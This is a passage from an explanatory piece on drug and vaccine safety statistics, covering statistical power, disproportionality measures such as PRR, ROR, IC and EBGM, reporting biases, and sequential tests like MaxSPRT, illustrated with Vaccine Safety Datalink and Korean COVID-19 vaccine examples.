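Real studies usually need more expected cases than the approximation gives, because the number of cases in their comparison group also varies by chance. *Safety study of live, oral human rotavirus vaccine* calculated that it needed 55,700 vaccinated infants and up to 167,100 others in each comparison group for 80 percent power to detect a relative risk of 2.5. At the rate it assumed, about 7 cases would occur by chance among the vaccinated infants, whereas the approximation gives 4.6.

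Power calculations are most useful before the count is known. Some journal reviewers ask researchers to recalculate power afterwards from the observed effect. *Risk factors for spontaneous abortion following hepatitis E vaccination* explains that this merely restates the p-value, and recommends reading the confidence interval instead.

### Why rare harms are easier to see than common ones

A few cases are enough to detect a raised risk when the illness almost never occurs without the product. *Rotavirus Vaccines and Intussusception in the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)* (Weintraub, 2013) reports six cases of intussusception in the week after 207,955 doses of Rotarix, another rotavirus vaccine, when 0.72 were expected. If the vaccine did not raise the risk, six or more cases would occur in about one in 10,000 samples of this size. Even the lower confidence limit is three times the expected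 risk, although the vaccine probably caused only about five of the cases.

Extra cases of a common illness are much harder to detect. Suppose 3,000 heart attacks are expected among a drug's users and the drug causes 90 more, an increase of 3 percent. There is only about an even chance that this would raise an alarm. Data from more users would help if the expected count were exact, but background rates are often wrong by far more than 3 percent, and a rate just 3 percent too high would hide the excess completely, however many people took the drug.

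A broad case definition can hide an increase in a rare harm among cases of a more common condition. *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool* (Serradell, Fretta and colleagues, 2025) describes a regulator's request to count sepsis together with multisystem inflammatory syndrome, a rare condition that can follow COVID-19. The syndrome affects roughly 1 child in 100,000 a year after infection, while sepsis affects 300 to 600 adults in 100,000. If one case of the syndrome and 450 of sepsis were expected, and a vaccine made the syndrome ten times as common, counting the syndrome alone would raise an alarm 99 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent if it were counted together with sepsis.

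### How far a null result should change beliefs

A null result should lower belief in a harm only to the extent that the harm would have made it less likely. Suppose analysts start with a 20 percent probability that a vaccine doubles the risk of an illness, and an 80 percent probability that it has no effect. Their test has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, so a harmless vaccine raises no alarm 95 percent of the time. With 15 percent power, a harmful one raises no alarm 85 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of harm after a null result is

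$$\frac{0.20\times 0.85}{0.20\times 0.85 + 0.80\times 0.95} = 18\%$$

With 90 percent power, it is

$$\frac{0.20\times 0.10}{0.20\times 0.10 + 0.80\times 0.95} = 2.6\%$$

The first result barely lowers the probability. About 20 independent null results from such weak tests would lower it as much as one null result from the strong test. Even the strong test is much less informative about smaller harms. In the power table, an expected count of 15 gives 92 percent power to detect a doubling but only 49 percent to detect a 50 percent increase.

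The count itself contains more information than the absence of an alarm. If $k$ cases occur, the odds that the relative risk is $R$ rather than 1 change by a factor of

$$R^k e^{-(R-1)E}$$

A result that is not statistically significant can still be evidence of harm. Weintraub's updated RotaTeq data had four cases in the week after a first dose, against 1.52 expected. The ratio was 2.6, with an interval from 0.72 to 6.7, so the result was not statistically significant. But four cases are $3^4 \times e^{-3.04} \approx 3.9$ times as probable if the vaccine triples the risk as they are if it has no effect. Someone who had given a tripled risk a 20 percent probability, with no effect as the only alternative, should have raised that probability to 49 percent.

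### Clearing products too early and warning too often

People who treat a non-significant result as clearance have some good reasons. Nobody can prove that a risk is zero, so a regulator who demanded proof would never clear anything. In most pairings of product and illness, the product does not cause the illness. If only 5 percent involve a real harm, a regulator who clears every product with a null result will be right at least 95 percent of the time.

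But that record comes almost entirely from the low starting probability. It would be nearly as good if the regulator never ran the test, and it gives little reassurance where there is already a reason for suspicion, as there was with RotaTeq. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two ways to stop bleeding from swollen veins. The trial enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had shown that it needed 1,800. It had a 5 percent chance of detecting the difference that mattered, but the researchers still declared the treatments equally effective.

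Those who treat every cluster as a warning can point to the harm that delay can cause. Altman and Bland question whether a lack of clear evidence justifies inaction when public health is at stake. Their examples of unresolved risks in 1995 included the possible spread of "mad cow disease" to people and a suggested link between cot deaths and antimony in mattresses. The next year, the British government announced a probable link between the cattle disease and a fatal human brain disease. An expert inquiry later rejected the mattress theory. Warning the public about every such possibility would have been justified for the cattle disease but would have needlessly frightened parents about mattresses.

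False warnings can also create a lot of work. Serradell and colleagues report that some COVID-19 vaccine manufacturers were calculating about 300 observed-to-expected estimates a month in early 2021 and more than 600 by late 2023. Some ratios were above 1, but no excess first noticed this way proved to be caused by a vaccine. The authors work for the manufacturers, which have an interest in doing fewer of these analyses. Still, so many comparisons were bound to produce some false alarms.

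Often the best response to a weak null result is to collect more data. In January 2024 the FDA found no link between suicidal thoughts and GLP-1 drugs, which are used for diabetes and obesity, but said it could not rule out a small risk because so few events had occurred. Two years later it had combined data from 91 trials covering 107,910 patients and studied the records of more than 2.2 million people starting treatment, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA moves to strike suicide risk warnings from 3 GLP-1s* (2026). The FDA (2026) again found no increased risk and asked manufacturers to remove the suicide risk warning from the labels.

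### Reporting an inconclusive result

Weintraub's slides contain a good model. They describe an excess of one case per 65,287 first doses of RotaTeq as reliably excluded, and add that the data cannot rule out a lower risk. A fuller statement would also give the assumptions and the power. For five cases in a million doses, with five expected, it could read:

> We received reports of 5 cases within the risk window after 1 million doses, and we expected 5 by chance. The ratio of observed to expected cases is 1.0 (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 2.3). If every case was reported and our background rate is correct, we can rule out an increase of more than 7 cases per million doses. If only half were reported, that limit rises to 18. A smaller increase remains possible. Even with complete reporting, this analysis had only a 54 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the risk. We will repeat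 it at 2 million doses, when that chance will be 84 percent.

The data do not support the conclusion "no increased risk." "No statistically significant increase" is accurate, but readers who don't know the statistical power are likely to take it to mean the same thing.

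## Finding alarms in reports when the number of users is unknown

Every calculation so far has started from a number of doses or people. Regulators often don't have that number, especially for drugs that pharmacies have sold for years. Disproportionality analysis uses only the reports, and raises an alarm if a harm makes up a much larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports.

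The idea predates the software that now applies it. In the Uppsala Monitoring Centre podcast episode *How to perform better disproportionality analyses*, the Dutch pharmacologist Eugene van Puijenbroek describes the system that Ed Napke, a Canadian safety specialist, used in the 1960s. Napke filed colour-coded reports in a cabinet of open pigeonholes and looked more closely when one colour began to stand out.

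Today's analysts sort every report in a database into one of four groups and count them:

| | Reports of the event | Reports of other events |
|---|---|---|
| Product of interest | $a$ | $b$ |
| All other products | $c$ | $d$ |

The event's share of the product's reports is $a/(a+b)$. If twice as many people take the product, $a$ and $b$ both double and the share stays the same. It also stays the same if doctors report only a tenth of all events among the product's users. Analysts can therefore use the method without knowing the number of users or the fraction of events reported, provided that fraction is about the same for this event as for the product's other events, which it often isn't.

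### Four measures and their thresholds

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of the product's reports by its share of all other reports. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} \qquad\qquad \text{ROR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d} = \frac{ad}{bc}$$

The 95 percent interval for the ROR runs from $\text{ROR}\times e^{-1.96s}$ to $\text{ROR}\times e^{1.96s}$, where $s = \sqrt{1/a+1/b+1/c+1/d}$. When the event is rare, the two ratios are almost equal.

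The other two measures start from the number of reports that the pair would have if product and event were unrelated. With $N$ reports in the whole database, that number is

$$E = \frac{(a+b)(a+c)}{N}$$

This differs from the expected count of the earlier sections, because it comes from reports alone and not from how often people fall ill. With $O = a$ for the observed reports, the information component (IC) is

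$$\text{IC} = \log_2\frac{O+0.5}{E+0.5}$$

An information component (IC) of 0 means there were as many reports as expected. Each extra point means the ratio of observed to expected reports doubles, after 0.5 is added to both counts. Adding 0.5 pulls the IC towards 0 when there are few reports, which statisticians call shrinkage.

The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) also uses shrinkage, but takes its strength from the data. Analysts first fit a mixture of two gamma distributions to the observed-to-expected ratios of every pair in the database, which describes how large such ratios usually are. For each pair, they then use Bayes' rule to combine this distribution with the pair's own count. The result is a distribution for the pair's true ratio $\lambda$, and the EBGM is its geometric mean:

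$$\text{EBGM} = e^{\,\mathrm{E}[\ln\lambda\,\mid\,O]}$$

EB05 is the value that $\lambda$ has a 95 percent probability of exceeding.

| Measure | Usual alarm threshold | Prominent user |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 3 reports, PRR at least 2 and chi-squared at least 4 | European Medicines Agency, formerly |
| ROR | At least 3 reports and lower 95% limit above 1 | European Medicines Agency |
| IC | Lower 95% limit above 0 | Uppsala Monitoring Centre |
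| EBGM | EB05 at least 2 | FDA |

Chi-squared measures how far the four counts are from what we would expect if the product and event were unrelated, and a value of 4 corresponds to a p-value just under 5 percent. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, in Sweden, runs VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database of adverse event reports.

The thresholds are conventions. *Data Mining in Drug Safety* (Deshpande, Gogolak and Weiss Smith, 2010) found 41 published analyses that clearly stated a threshold. For the PRR alone, some used 1.0, some 1.5 and some 2.0, with or without a chi-squared test. These choices matter more than the choice of measure. According to the European Medicines Agency, the measures can perform about equally well if analysts set suitable thresholds.

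### Three reports and thirty at the same ratio

Suppose a database holds a million reports on other products, of which 5,000 (0.5 percent) mention liver failure. A new drug has 100 reports, and three of them mention liver failure. An older drug has 1,000 reports, and 30 of them do. Liver failure makes up 3 percent of the reports for each drug, so both have a PRR of 6.

| | New drug | Older drug |
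|---|---|---|
| Reports of liver failure, $a$ | 3 | 30 |
| Other reports on the drug, $b$ | 97 | 970 |
| Expected reports of liver failure, $E$ | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| PRR | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Chi-squared | 8.0 | 120 |
| ROR (95% interval) | 6.2 (2.0 to 19) | 6.2 (4.3 to 8.9) |
| IC (lower limit) | 1.8 (−0.2) | 2.5 (1.9) |
| EBGM, simplified (EB05) | 1.8 (0.8) | 4.5 (3.3) |

By the usual thresholds, the older drug raises an alarm on all four measures. The new drug raises one on the PRR and the ROR but not on the IC or the EBGM.

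The EBGM figures are simplified because the real calculation needs the whole database. They use a single gamma distribution instead of the fitted mixture, which has the same effect as adding two imaginary reports to both the observed and the expected number. The average ratio becomes $(3+2)/(0.5+2) = 2.0$ for the new drug and $(30+2)/(5+2) = 4.6$ for the older drug. The geometric means are slightly lower. The imaginary reports change the new drug's ratio much more because it is based on only three real reports, compared with 30 for the older drug.

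This treatment is reasonable, since chance could easily explain the new drug's figures. If 0.5 reports are expected, three or more will occur by chance 1.4 percent of the time. If five are expected, thirty or more will occur by chance less than once in a trillion times.

But if the new drug does damage the liver, shrinkage delays the alarm. With one report of liver failure a month and a steady ratio of 6, the PRR and ROR reach their thresholds in the third month and the IC in the fourth, but the simplified EB05 reaches 2 only in the eleventh. The delay is longer for weaker effects. At a steady ratio of 3, the PRR rule is met after five reports and the EB05 rule after 34.

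If the true ratio is below 2, the EB05 rule will probably never raise an alarm, however many reports arrive. The European Medicines Agency warns against setting the threshold for the lower limit above 1, because a modest increase in risk could then go unnoticed. It prefers to control false alarms by requiring more reports.

### Screening many pairs at once

A regulator who follows 2,000 products and 5,000 kinds of event has 10 million possible pairs to check. Most never appear in a report, but enough do to produce many coincidences. The next table shows what happens with 100,000 harmless pairs that each have 0.5 expected reports.

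| Rule | Reports needed for an alarm | False alarms among 100,000 harmless pairs |
|---|---|---|
| PRR or ROR | 3 | about 1,400 |
| IC | 4 | about 175 |
| EB05, simplified | 8 | fewer than 1 |

Shrinkage greatly reduces the false alarms here, although it wasn't designed to limit them to a set number. Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025) make this point about the IC in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*. They suggest that analysts who run many versions of an analysis use 99 percent intervals or a method that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Repeating the whole scan every month produces more false alarms, which the next section covers.

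Real databases have shown the same pattern. *Safety Surveillance of Pneumococcal Vaccine Using Three Algorithms* found that the EBGM raised fewer alarms than the PRR, ROR or IC. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* reported that screening with the PRR in Europe regularly left staff with large numbers of alarms to check by hand.

### How often the alarms are right

In *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* (2021), Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues tested the ROR and the IC on drug-event pairs that other researchers had already classified using drug labels and published studies. They had judged that the drug causes the event in 165 pairs and does not in 234. The events were heart attack, stomach or bowel bleeding, acute kidney injury and acute liver injury. The reports came from VigiBase,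 which held more than 21 million at the end of 2019.

| Reports used | Measure | Real reactions detected | False alarms among harmless pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports naming the drug as a suspect | ROR | 64% | 7.3% |
| All reports naming the drug as a suspect | IC | 64% | 6.8% |
| Only the first five years after approval | ROR | 40% | 3.4% |
| Only the first five years after approval | IC | 36% | 3.0% |

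The early figures are the most relevant to a new product, and by those figures these methods missed more than half of the real reactions, partly because there were too few reports. In the five-year analysis, about half of all pairs had fewer than three reports, so the team didn't calculate an ROR for them. *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* likewise found that the ROR's sensitivity rose from 60 percent with a minimum of five reports to 74 percent with a minimum of 15.

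In the test set, where 40 percent of the pairs were real reactions, 86 percent of the ROR's alarms were correct. But if only 1 percent of the pairs in a routine scan are real, about one in 12 of the ROR's alarms will be correct.

The test may also have been too easy, because doctors already knew about most of these reactions, and people are more likely to report a reaction they know about. *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* (Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues, 2014) argues that tests on familiar reactions don't show how well a method would find new ones. It provides a harder test, built from 62 reactions that the FDA added to drug labels in 2013 and 75 control pairs, so that researchers can run a method on data from before each label change.

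Khouri and colleagues also tried seven versions of each analysis, for example using only American reports or only reports from health professionals. For almost 60 percent of the pairs, only some versions raised an alarm, so an author could often find a version that gave the answer they wanted. The team recommends publishing the analysis plan in advance and reporting all the versions, partly because pairs that raised alarms in more versions were more likely to be real.

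### How reporting habits distort the ratio

All four measures depend on what people choose to report. Fusaroli and colleagues used VigiBase to show how this can create false alarms and hide real ones.

Publicity is the best-known cause. Up to 1998, VigiBase held one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, against 0.03 expected. The raw ratio was above 30, but shrinkage kept a single report from raising an alarm. Then a fraudulent paper, since retracted, claimed that the vaccine caused autism. In 1999 there were 42 reports against 0.4 expected, which no reasonable amount of shrinkage would hold back. Reports of autism after other vaccines also became disproportionate. When a score jumps, analysts should therefore compare the date with those of news stories, official warnings and lawsuits. (Databases of AI incidents that rely on news stories have a similar weakness.)

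Publicity about one product can also hide another product's harm, an effect called masking. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a well-known cause of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, and account for 43 percent of VigiBase's reports of it. Those reports make $c$ larger, which raises the expected number for every other drug. In 2003 the antidepressant venlafaxine had 15 reports of rhabdomyolysis against 23 expected, so there was no alarm. With the statin reports removed, it had 14 against 6 expected, enough for an alarm. The analysis that included the statin reports didn't raise an alarm until 2010.

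Sometimes the supposed harm is the illness that the drug treats. Lanadelumab is prescribed only for hereditary angioedema, an inherited disorder that causes swelling. VigiBase has 1,707 reports that list the disorder as an adverse event of the drug, when only 0.6 were expected. Anyone who knows what lanadelumab is for will see the mistake, but no one could detect it from the statistics alone.

The mistake is harder to spot when the illness being treated raises the risk of another condition. Insulin has 167 reports of ischaemic stroke (a stroke caused by a blocked artery) against 114 expected, but diabetes itself makes strokes more likely. Among reports that give diabetes as the reason for treatment, insulin has 81 reports of ischaemic stroke against 166 expected, so the excess disappears.

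The formulas also count every report as separate evidence. If two of the new drug's three reports of liver failure describe the same patient, only two cases remain and the drug no longer meets the minimum of three. Lawsuits can inflate counts on a larger scale. The chemotherapy drug docetaxel has 886 reports of anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure, against 101 expected. But 95 percent of them list the same seven complaints, including hair loss, pain and emotional distress. That combination occurs only six other times in VigiBase. A single court case probably generated these reports. Without them, the count is 67 against 97 expected.

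Analysts can correct for some of these problems by comparing only similar reports. The polio vaccine has 36 reports of stunted growth against an expected 11, but the expected number is low because most other reports concern adults, who have finished growing. Among children under 2, there are 34 reports against an expected 31. According to the European Medicines Agency, analysing such subgroups separately has improved sensitivity and accuracy in large international databases, though small databases may have too few reports to do this.

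However, a badly chosen subgroup can hide a real reaction. The cancer drug pembrolizumab is known to damage the heart, and it has 359 reports of heart failure against 152 expected. Counting only serious reports changes the figures to 261 against 291 expected, which removes the alarm. Patients on pembrolizumab are frail, so an unusually large share of their reports count as serious whatever the event, and heart failure no longer stands out among them.

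### Why the ratio is not a risk

A drug's proportional reporting ratio (PRR) for one side effect falls when the drug has many reports of another. For example, two hypothetical drugs cause liver failure equally often. A million people have taken each drug, and each has 30 reports of liver failure. The first drug has 1,000 reports in total, while the second has 10,000 because it also causes a lot of nausea. Liver failure makes up 3 percent of the first drug's reports and 0.3 percent of the second's. If it makes up 0.5 percent of other products' reports, the PRRs are 6 and 0.6, and the second drug wrongly looks ten times safer for the liver.

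A drug that doubled the risk of every illness could have a PRR near 1 for all of them, so a low PRR doesn't show that a drug is safe. A PRR of 6 doesn't mean that users have six times the usual risk. It also doesn't measure how common the harm is, which could affect one user in a hundred or one in a million.

The European Medicines Agency cites research that found a correlation between disproportionality ratios and the relative risks from formal studies, but *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* describes the correlation as weak and limited to known reactions. The ratios are useful for deciding which reports to read first, but not for telling a patient which of two drugs is safer.

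### The flood of weak database studies

Many researchers ignore these limits in published papers. Anyone can use the FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), the agency's main database for drugs, and the calculations take little time. About 100 studies searched it for drug safety alarms in 2021 and about 600 in 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025). By September, the 2025 total had passed the total for 2024.

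One of the papers reported pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs) as a possible harm of sildenafil, which doctors prescribe for that condition. Charles Khouri, who led the VigiBase test described above, told Retraction Watch that many of the papers have no research question. He didn't think they were fake, which makes them hard to retract. In *The Rising Misuse of Pharmacovigilance Reporting Systems* (2025), specialists in the field warn that many of these papers are hard to distinguish from the output of paper mills, businesses that mass-produce research papers for sale.

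Using several measures at once can make a weak study look rigorous. *Pharmacovigilance study on old drugs repurposed for rare diseases across different indications*, which examined the drug fenfluramine, counted an event only if it passed the thresholds for all four measures. But the formula it prints for the EBGM is the plain observed-to-expected ratio, without shrinkage. For the new drug with three reports of liver failure, that formula gives a lower limit of 2.3, which passes the threshold of 2, whereas the simplified calculation with shrinkage gave 0.8. Even with correct formulas, using all four measures would add little, because they all use the same four counts and inherit the same distortions.

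Journals have begun to restrict these studies. In 2024 *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* published 174 of them, nearly 60 percent of its papers, and in July 2025 it stopped considering any that its editors had not invited. The publisher Frontiers has required independent validation of studies based on public health datasets since May 2025. Retraction Watch reported that *Frontiers in Pharmacology* had rejected 739 FAERS submissions since July 2024.

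Other specialists have tried to improve the papers. *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) presents READUS-PV, a guideline that 34 experts from universities, companies and regulators developed on what articles and abstracts should report about methods and results. Clear reporting makes a bad analysis easier to recognise but doesn't improve it. Authors who want only a quick publication also have little reason to follow a voluntary guideline.

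### Whether to move beyond the crude ratio

*Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* argues that the existing measures are all variations on one idea, so real progress may require a different approach. The VigiBase test supports the first claim, since the ROR and the IC performed almost identically. False alarms waste staff time, and Fusaroli warns in the Uppsala Monitoring Centre podcast that patients may also stop taking a useful drug because of an unconfirmed alarm, and that specialists who hear too many may stop paying attention.

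*The evolving role of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (2024) argues for keeping the method because nothing else finds rare and unexpected reactions as quickly. Khouri himself estimates that perhaps 60 to 70 percent of the label changes made after a drug goes on sale come from databases like FAERS. One disproportionality analysis found a possible link between the diabetes drug pioglitazone and bladder cancer, and later studies supported it.

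These positions are compatible, because a ratio can justify reading reports without justifying a published paper. Sometimes the reports are convincing even when there are no more of them than expected. VigiBase has 31 reports of skin reactions to sunlight among users of the asthma drug montelukast, against 37 expected. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre still identified a signal in 2009, when it had only 16 cases. In four of them the reaction cleared up after the patient stopped the drug, and in two of the four it came back when the patient took it again.

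Fusaroli opposes a ban on disproportionality papers, partly because rejected authors will go to other journals. He would require each paper to include a review of the individual cases and a comparison with other evidence. That standard would be hard to meet with FAERS, because its public files leave out the written case descriptions to protect patients' privacy. Outside researchers may have to request them under freedom of information law. Having to make these requests would discourage anyone producing papers in bulk, but it would also slow careful researchers who have found something worth checking.

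## Looking repeatedly as data accumulate

The calculations so far assume that analysts look at the data once. The Vaccine Safety Datalink updates its counts every week, and an AI developer might check a count every day during a staged release. Each look adds another chance of a false alarm, so if the probability is 5 percent at every look, the probability of at least one false alarm overall is higher than 5 percent.

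Suppose analysts test a harmless product every week at the 5 percent level. If each test uses only that week's new cases, the tests are independent, and the probability of at least one false alarm in $n$ weeks is $1-0.95^n$. Analysts more commonly test all the cases collected so far, so successive tests share most of their data and the probability climbs more slowly. The last column gives this probability for a two-sided test of normally distributed data.

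| Weekly tests | At least one false alarm, new cases only | At least one false alarm, all cases so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |

Testing that never stops will eventually produce a false alarm. With small counts, repeated looks inflate the error less at first, because thresholds must be whole numbers and most are stricter than 5 percent. For example, if two new cases are expected between looks, the thresholds for testing each of five looks on its own are 6, 9, 11, 14 and 16 cases. A harmless product has an 8.4 percent chance of reaching at least one of them.

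A sequential test uses higher thresholds, so that the probability of a false alarm over the whole period of surveillance stays at 5 percent.

### Wald's test and its preset relative risk

The statistician Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test in 1945, and manufacturers used it to monitor production. It compares two exact hypotheses, a relative risk of 1 and a relative risk of $r$ that the analyst fixes in advance. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* sets out the version for Poisson counts. With $c$ cases observed and $u$ expected so far, the log-likelihood ratio is

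$$\text{LLR} = c\ln r-(r-1)u$$

This is the logarithm of the factor, introduced in the section on null results, by which a count changes the odds of harm. For a 5 percent false-alarm probability and 80 percent power, the upper limit is about $\ln(0.80/0.05)=2.77$ and the lower limit is about $\ln(0.20/0.95)=-1.56$. Analysts raise an alarm if the logarithm reaches the upper limit, conclude that there is no excess if it reaches the lower limit, and otherwise keep collecting data.

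The result can depend heavily on $r$. Suppose 180 cases occur when 150 were expected, a ratio of 1.2. With $r=1.2$ the LLR is 2.8, which triggers an alarm. With $r=2$ it is −25, and the test would have cleared the product long before. Both results are correct for the hypotheses compared. The second test compares ratios of 1 and 2, and the observed 1.2 is much closer to 1.

Davis (2013) recalls in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* that the Datalink's researchers had little basis for choosing a relative risk for a new childhood vaccine, so they tried both 1.2 and 2.0 and got opposite conclusions.

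### The maximized test

Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the project, replaced the preset value with whichever relative risk above 1 fits the data best. That value is simply the observed ratio, $c/u$. Substituting it for $r$ gives the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT:

$$\text{LLR} = u-c+c\ln\frac{c}{u} \qquad \text{for } c>u$$

If $c$ is no higher than $u$, the LLR is 0. An alarm is raised when the LLR reaches a critical value. If that hasn't happened by the time the expected count reaches a preset maximum, $T$, surveillance ends without an alarm. The critical value depends on $T$, because a larger $T$ allows more opportunities for a false alarm.

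Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give exact critical values for a 5 percent overall false-alarm probability. For $T=10$ the value is 3.47. In this invented example, analysts look five times:

| Look | Expected so far, $u$ | Observed so far, $c$ | LLR | p-value if this were the only look | MaxSPRT alarm at 3.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
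| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.77 | 14% | No |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 2.30 | 2.1% | No |
| 3 | 6 | 13 | 3.05 | 0.9% | No |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 3.09 | 0.8% | No |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 3.86 | 0.3% | **Yes** |

At the fifth look the LLR is $10-20+20\ln 2=3.86$, so the alarm sounds. An analyst who ignored the repeated testing would have raised it at the second look. For a single planned look at 10 expected cases the threshold would be 16 cases, but MaxSPRT requires 20. (The published critical value allows for a test after every case, so with only five looks the true false-alarm probability is somewhat below 5 percent.)

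### What each design choice costs

The next table uses Kulldorff and Silva's figures to show how the maximum length affects the test. The last two columns give the expected count at the time of the alarm, averaged over the runs that raise one.

| Maximum expected count, $T$ | Critical value | Power, relative risk 1.5 | Power, relative risk 2 | Expected count at alarm, relative risk 2 | Expected count at alarm, relative risk 4 |
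|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.30 | 19% | 45% | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.47 | 28% | 69% | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 3.63 | 45% | 92% | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 3.82 | 80% | over 99.9% | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.95 | 98% | over 99.9% | 9.3 | 1.5 |

Repeated looks reduce power. One look at 10 expected cases would detect a doubling of risk 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent here. A longer plan recovers that power and hardly delays the alarm for a large risk. Its main drawback is that a harmless product stays under surveillance for longer. Kulldorff and Silva consider the longer plan worthwhile. In a clinical trial every extra patient is expensive, but a surveillance system that is already running can continue for a few more months at little cost. A late alarm is a much more serious problem, because most people using the product are outside the system and continue to be exposed.

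Analysts can also require a minimum number of cases before an alarm. Without a minimum, and with $T=10$, a single case raises an alarm if it appears before 0.012 cases were expected. Requiring at least four cases prevents false alarms from very early coincidences, so the critical value can fall to 2.92. In the example above, the alarm would then come at the third look, with 13 cases instead of 20.

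The gain is usually smaller. With $T=20$ and a doubled risk, raising the minimum from one case to six increases power from 92.1 to 94.8 percent and brings the average alarm forward from 6.96 expected cases to 6.57. But for a tenfold risk, the same change delays the average alarm from 0.28 expected cases to 0.60. Kulldorff and Silva recommend a minimum of four. Some earlier programmes required two or three cases without lowering the critical value, which made the test stricter than necessary.

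Analysts also choose what to compare the cases with. The Poisson form above uses a background rate, usually from past years. The binomial form uses cases from the same period, either in comparable people or in the same people at another time. If the comparison time is $z$ times as long as the risk window and the product has no effect, each case has a probability of $1/(1+z)$ of falling in the risk window.

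*Vaccine safety surveillance with self-controlled study designs* (Nieminen, 2017) applied the binomial form to Finnish records of febrile seizures (convulsions brought on by fever). The analysis compared days 0 to 13 after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with days 14 to 41 in the same children. If the vaccine had no effect, a third of the seizures would be expected in the first period. The test raised an alarm, as expected for a known reaction, when the relative risk was 1.59.

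Comparing people with themselves removes differences between them that stay constant, such as chronic illness. However, the binomial form needs more cases. If the two periods are equally long and the product has no effect, the probability that all of four cases fall in the risk window is $(1/2)^4$, or 6.25 percent, which is too high to count as significant at a single look. Analysts also have to wait for the comparison period to pass.

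The Poisson form treats the background rate as exact, but a rate estimated from few cases can be badly wrong. With ten past cases, the 95 percent interval runs from about half the estimate to nearly twice the estimate. The conditional version, CMaxSPRT, treats both the past and the current counts as subject to chance, so it takes stronger evidence to trigger an alarm. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, advise using it when the historical group is less than five times the size of the group to be monitored.

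All these versions also assume that a case, once counted, remains a case. In medical records and insurance claims, a later test or an audit may change the diagnosis. In Silva and Maro's simulations of the Poisson form, one case that later proved false raised the false-alarm probability from 4.8 to 8.5 percent, and three raised it to 17 percent. They propose setting thresholds that allow for a chosen number of such errors. For each error allowed, it took about two more cases to detect a doubled risk.

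Analysts can instead wait until the records are more complete. In some Datalink studies they have waited 12 weeks, according to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (2025), a review by Pfizer researchers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, when waiting was harder to justify, researchers used past delays to estimate how many cases were still missing and adjusted the expected count.

### The Datalink's ten alarms

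Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011), in *Active surveillance for adverse events*, reviewed three years of weekly monitoring in the Datalink, which then covered about 9.2 million people a year. The programme monitored five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each. Of the ten alarms it raised, nine turned out to be false and one led to a change in national vaccination policy.

That makes 25 to 35 vaccine-outcome pairs. If all were harmless and each had a 5 percent false-alarm probability, chance would have produced only one or two alarms. The investigators attributed some of the nine alarms to chance and others to imprecise background rates, changes over time in how doctors coded diagnoses, errors in the records and unsuitable comparison groups. They corrected some of these problems and concluded that others were unavoidable.

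The confirmed alarm concerned febrile seizures after MMRV, which combines the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine with the chickenpox vaccine. The researchers already knew that MMR could cause such seizures, so some increase was unsurprising. But according to Davis, children who received MMRV had about twice the risk of those who got the two vaccines as separate injections (relative risk 1.98, confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73). Seizures were most frequent 7 to 10 days after vaccination. Further analyses confirmed the difference, and CDC then recommended separate injections for children aged 12 to 47 months receiving their first dose, unless the parents preferred the combined vaccine.

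The absence of an alarm has also influenced decisions. In 2005, VAERS received a small cluster of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome after Menactra, a new meningitis vaccine. Researchers had been monitoring the vaccine in the Datalink since its release and had found no excess of the syndrome, and the national programme continued. Davis counts this as a success, though few people in the Datalink had yet received the vaccine and the researchers concluded that a definitive answer would require a much larger study.

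### The Korean COVID-19 vaccine study

The Korean analysis described in the first section used the Poisson form of MaxSPRT, with a minimum of two cases. Its first alarm for myocarditis came from data up to September 30, 2021, on people aged 18 to 39 who had received mRNA vaccines. Korea's health agency acknowledged the link in March 2022, more than five months later. Early detection mattered less for anaphylaxis because the agency had accepted from the beginning that the vaccines could cause it.

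A live system might have been slower. Jeong and colleagues simulated delays in the insurance data but note that real claims can take three to six months or longer to become available. By September 2021, reports from abroad had also made Korean doctors more likely to look for myocarditis, which may have raised the count.

The relative risks at the time of the alarm were often much too high:

| Reaction, age group and dose | Cases at alarm | Relative risk at alarm | Cases at end of study | Relative risk at end of study |
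|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myocarditis, 18–39, second mRNA dose | 7 | 9.3 | 115 | 5.8 |
| Anaphylaxis, 18–39, first mRNA dose | 2 | 67 | 133 | 17 |
| Anaphylaxis, 40–64, second viral vector dose | 2 | 29 | 11 | 2.1 |

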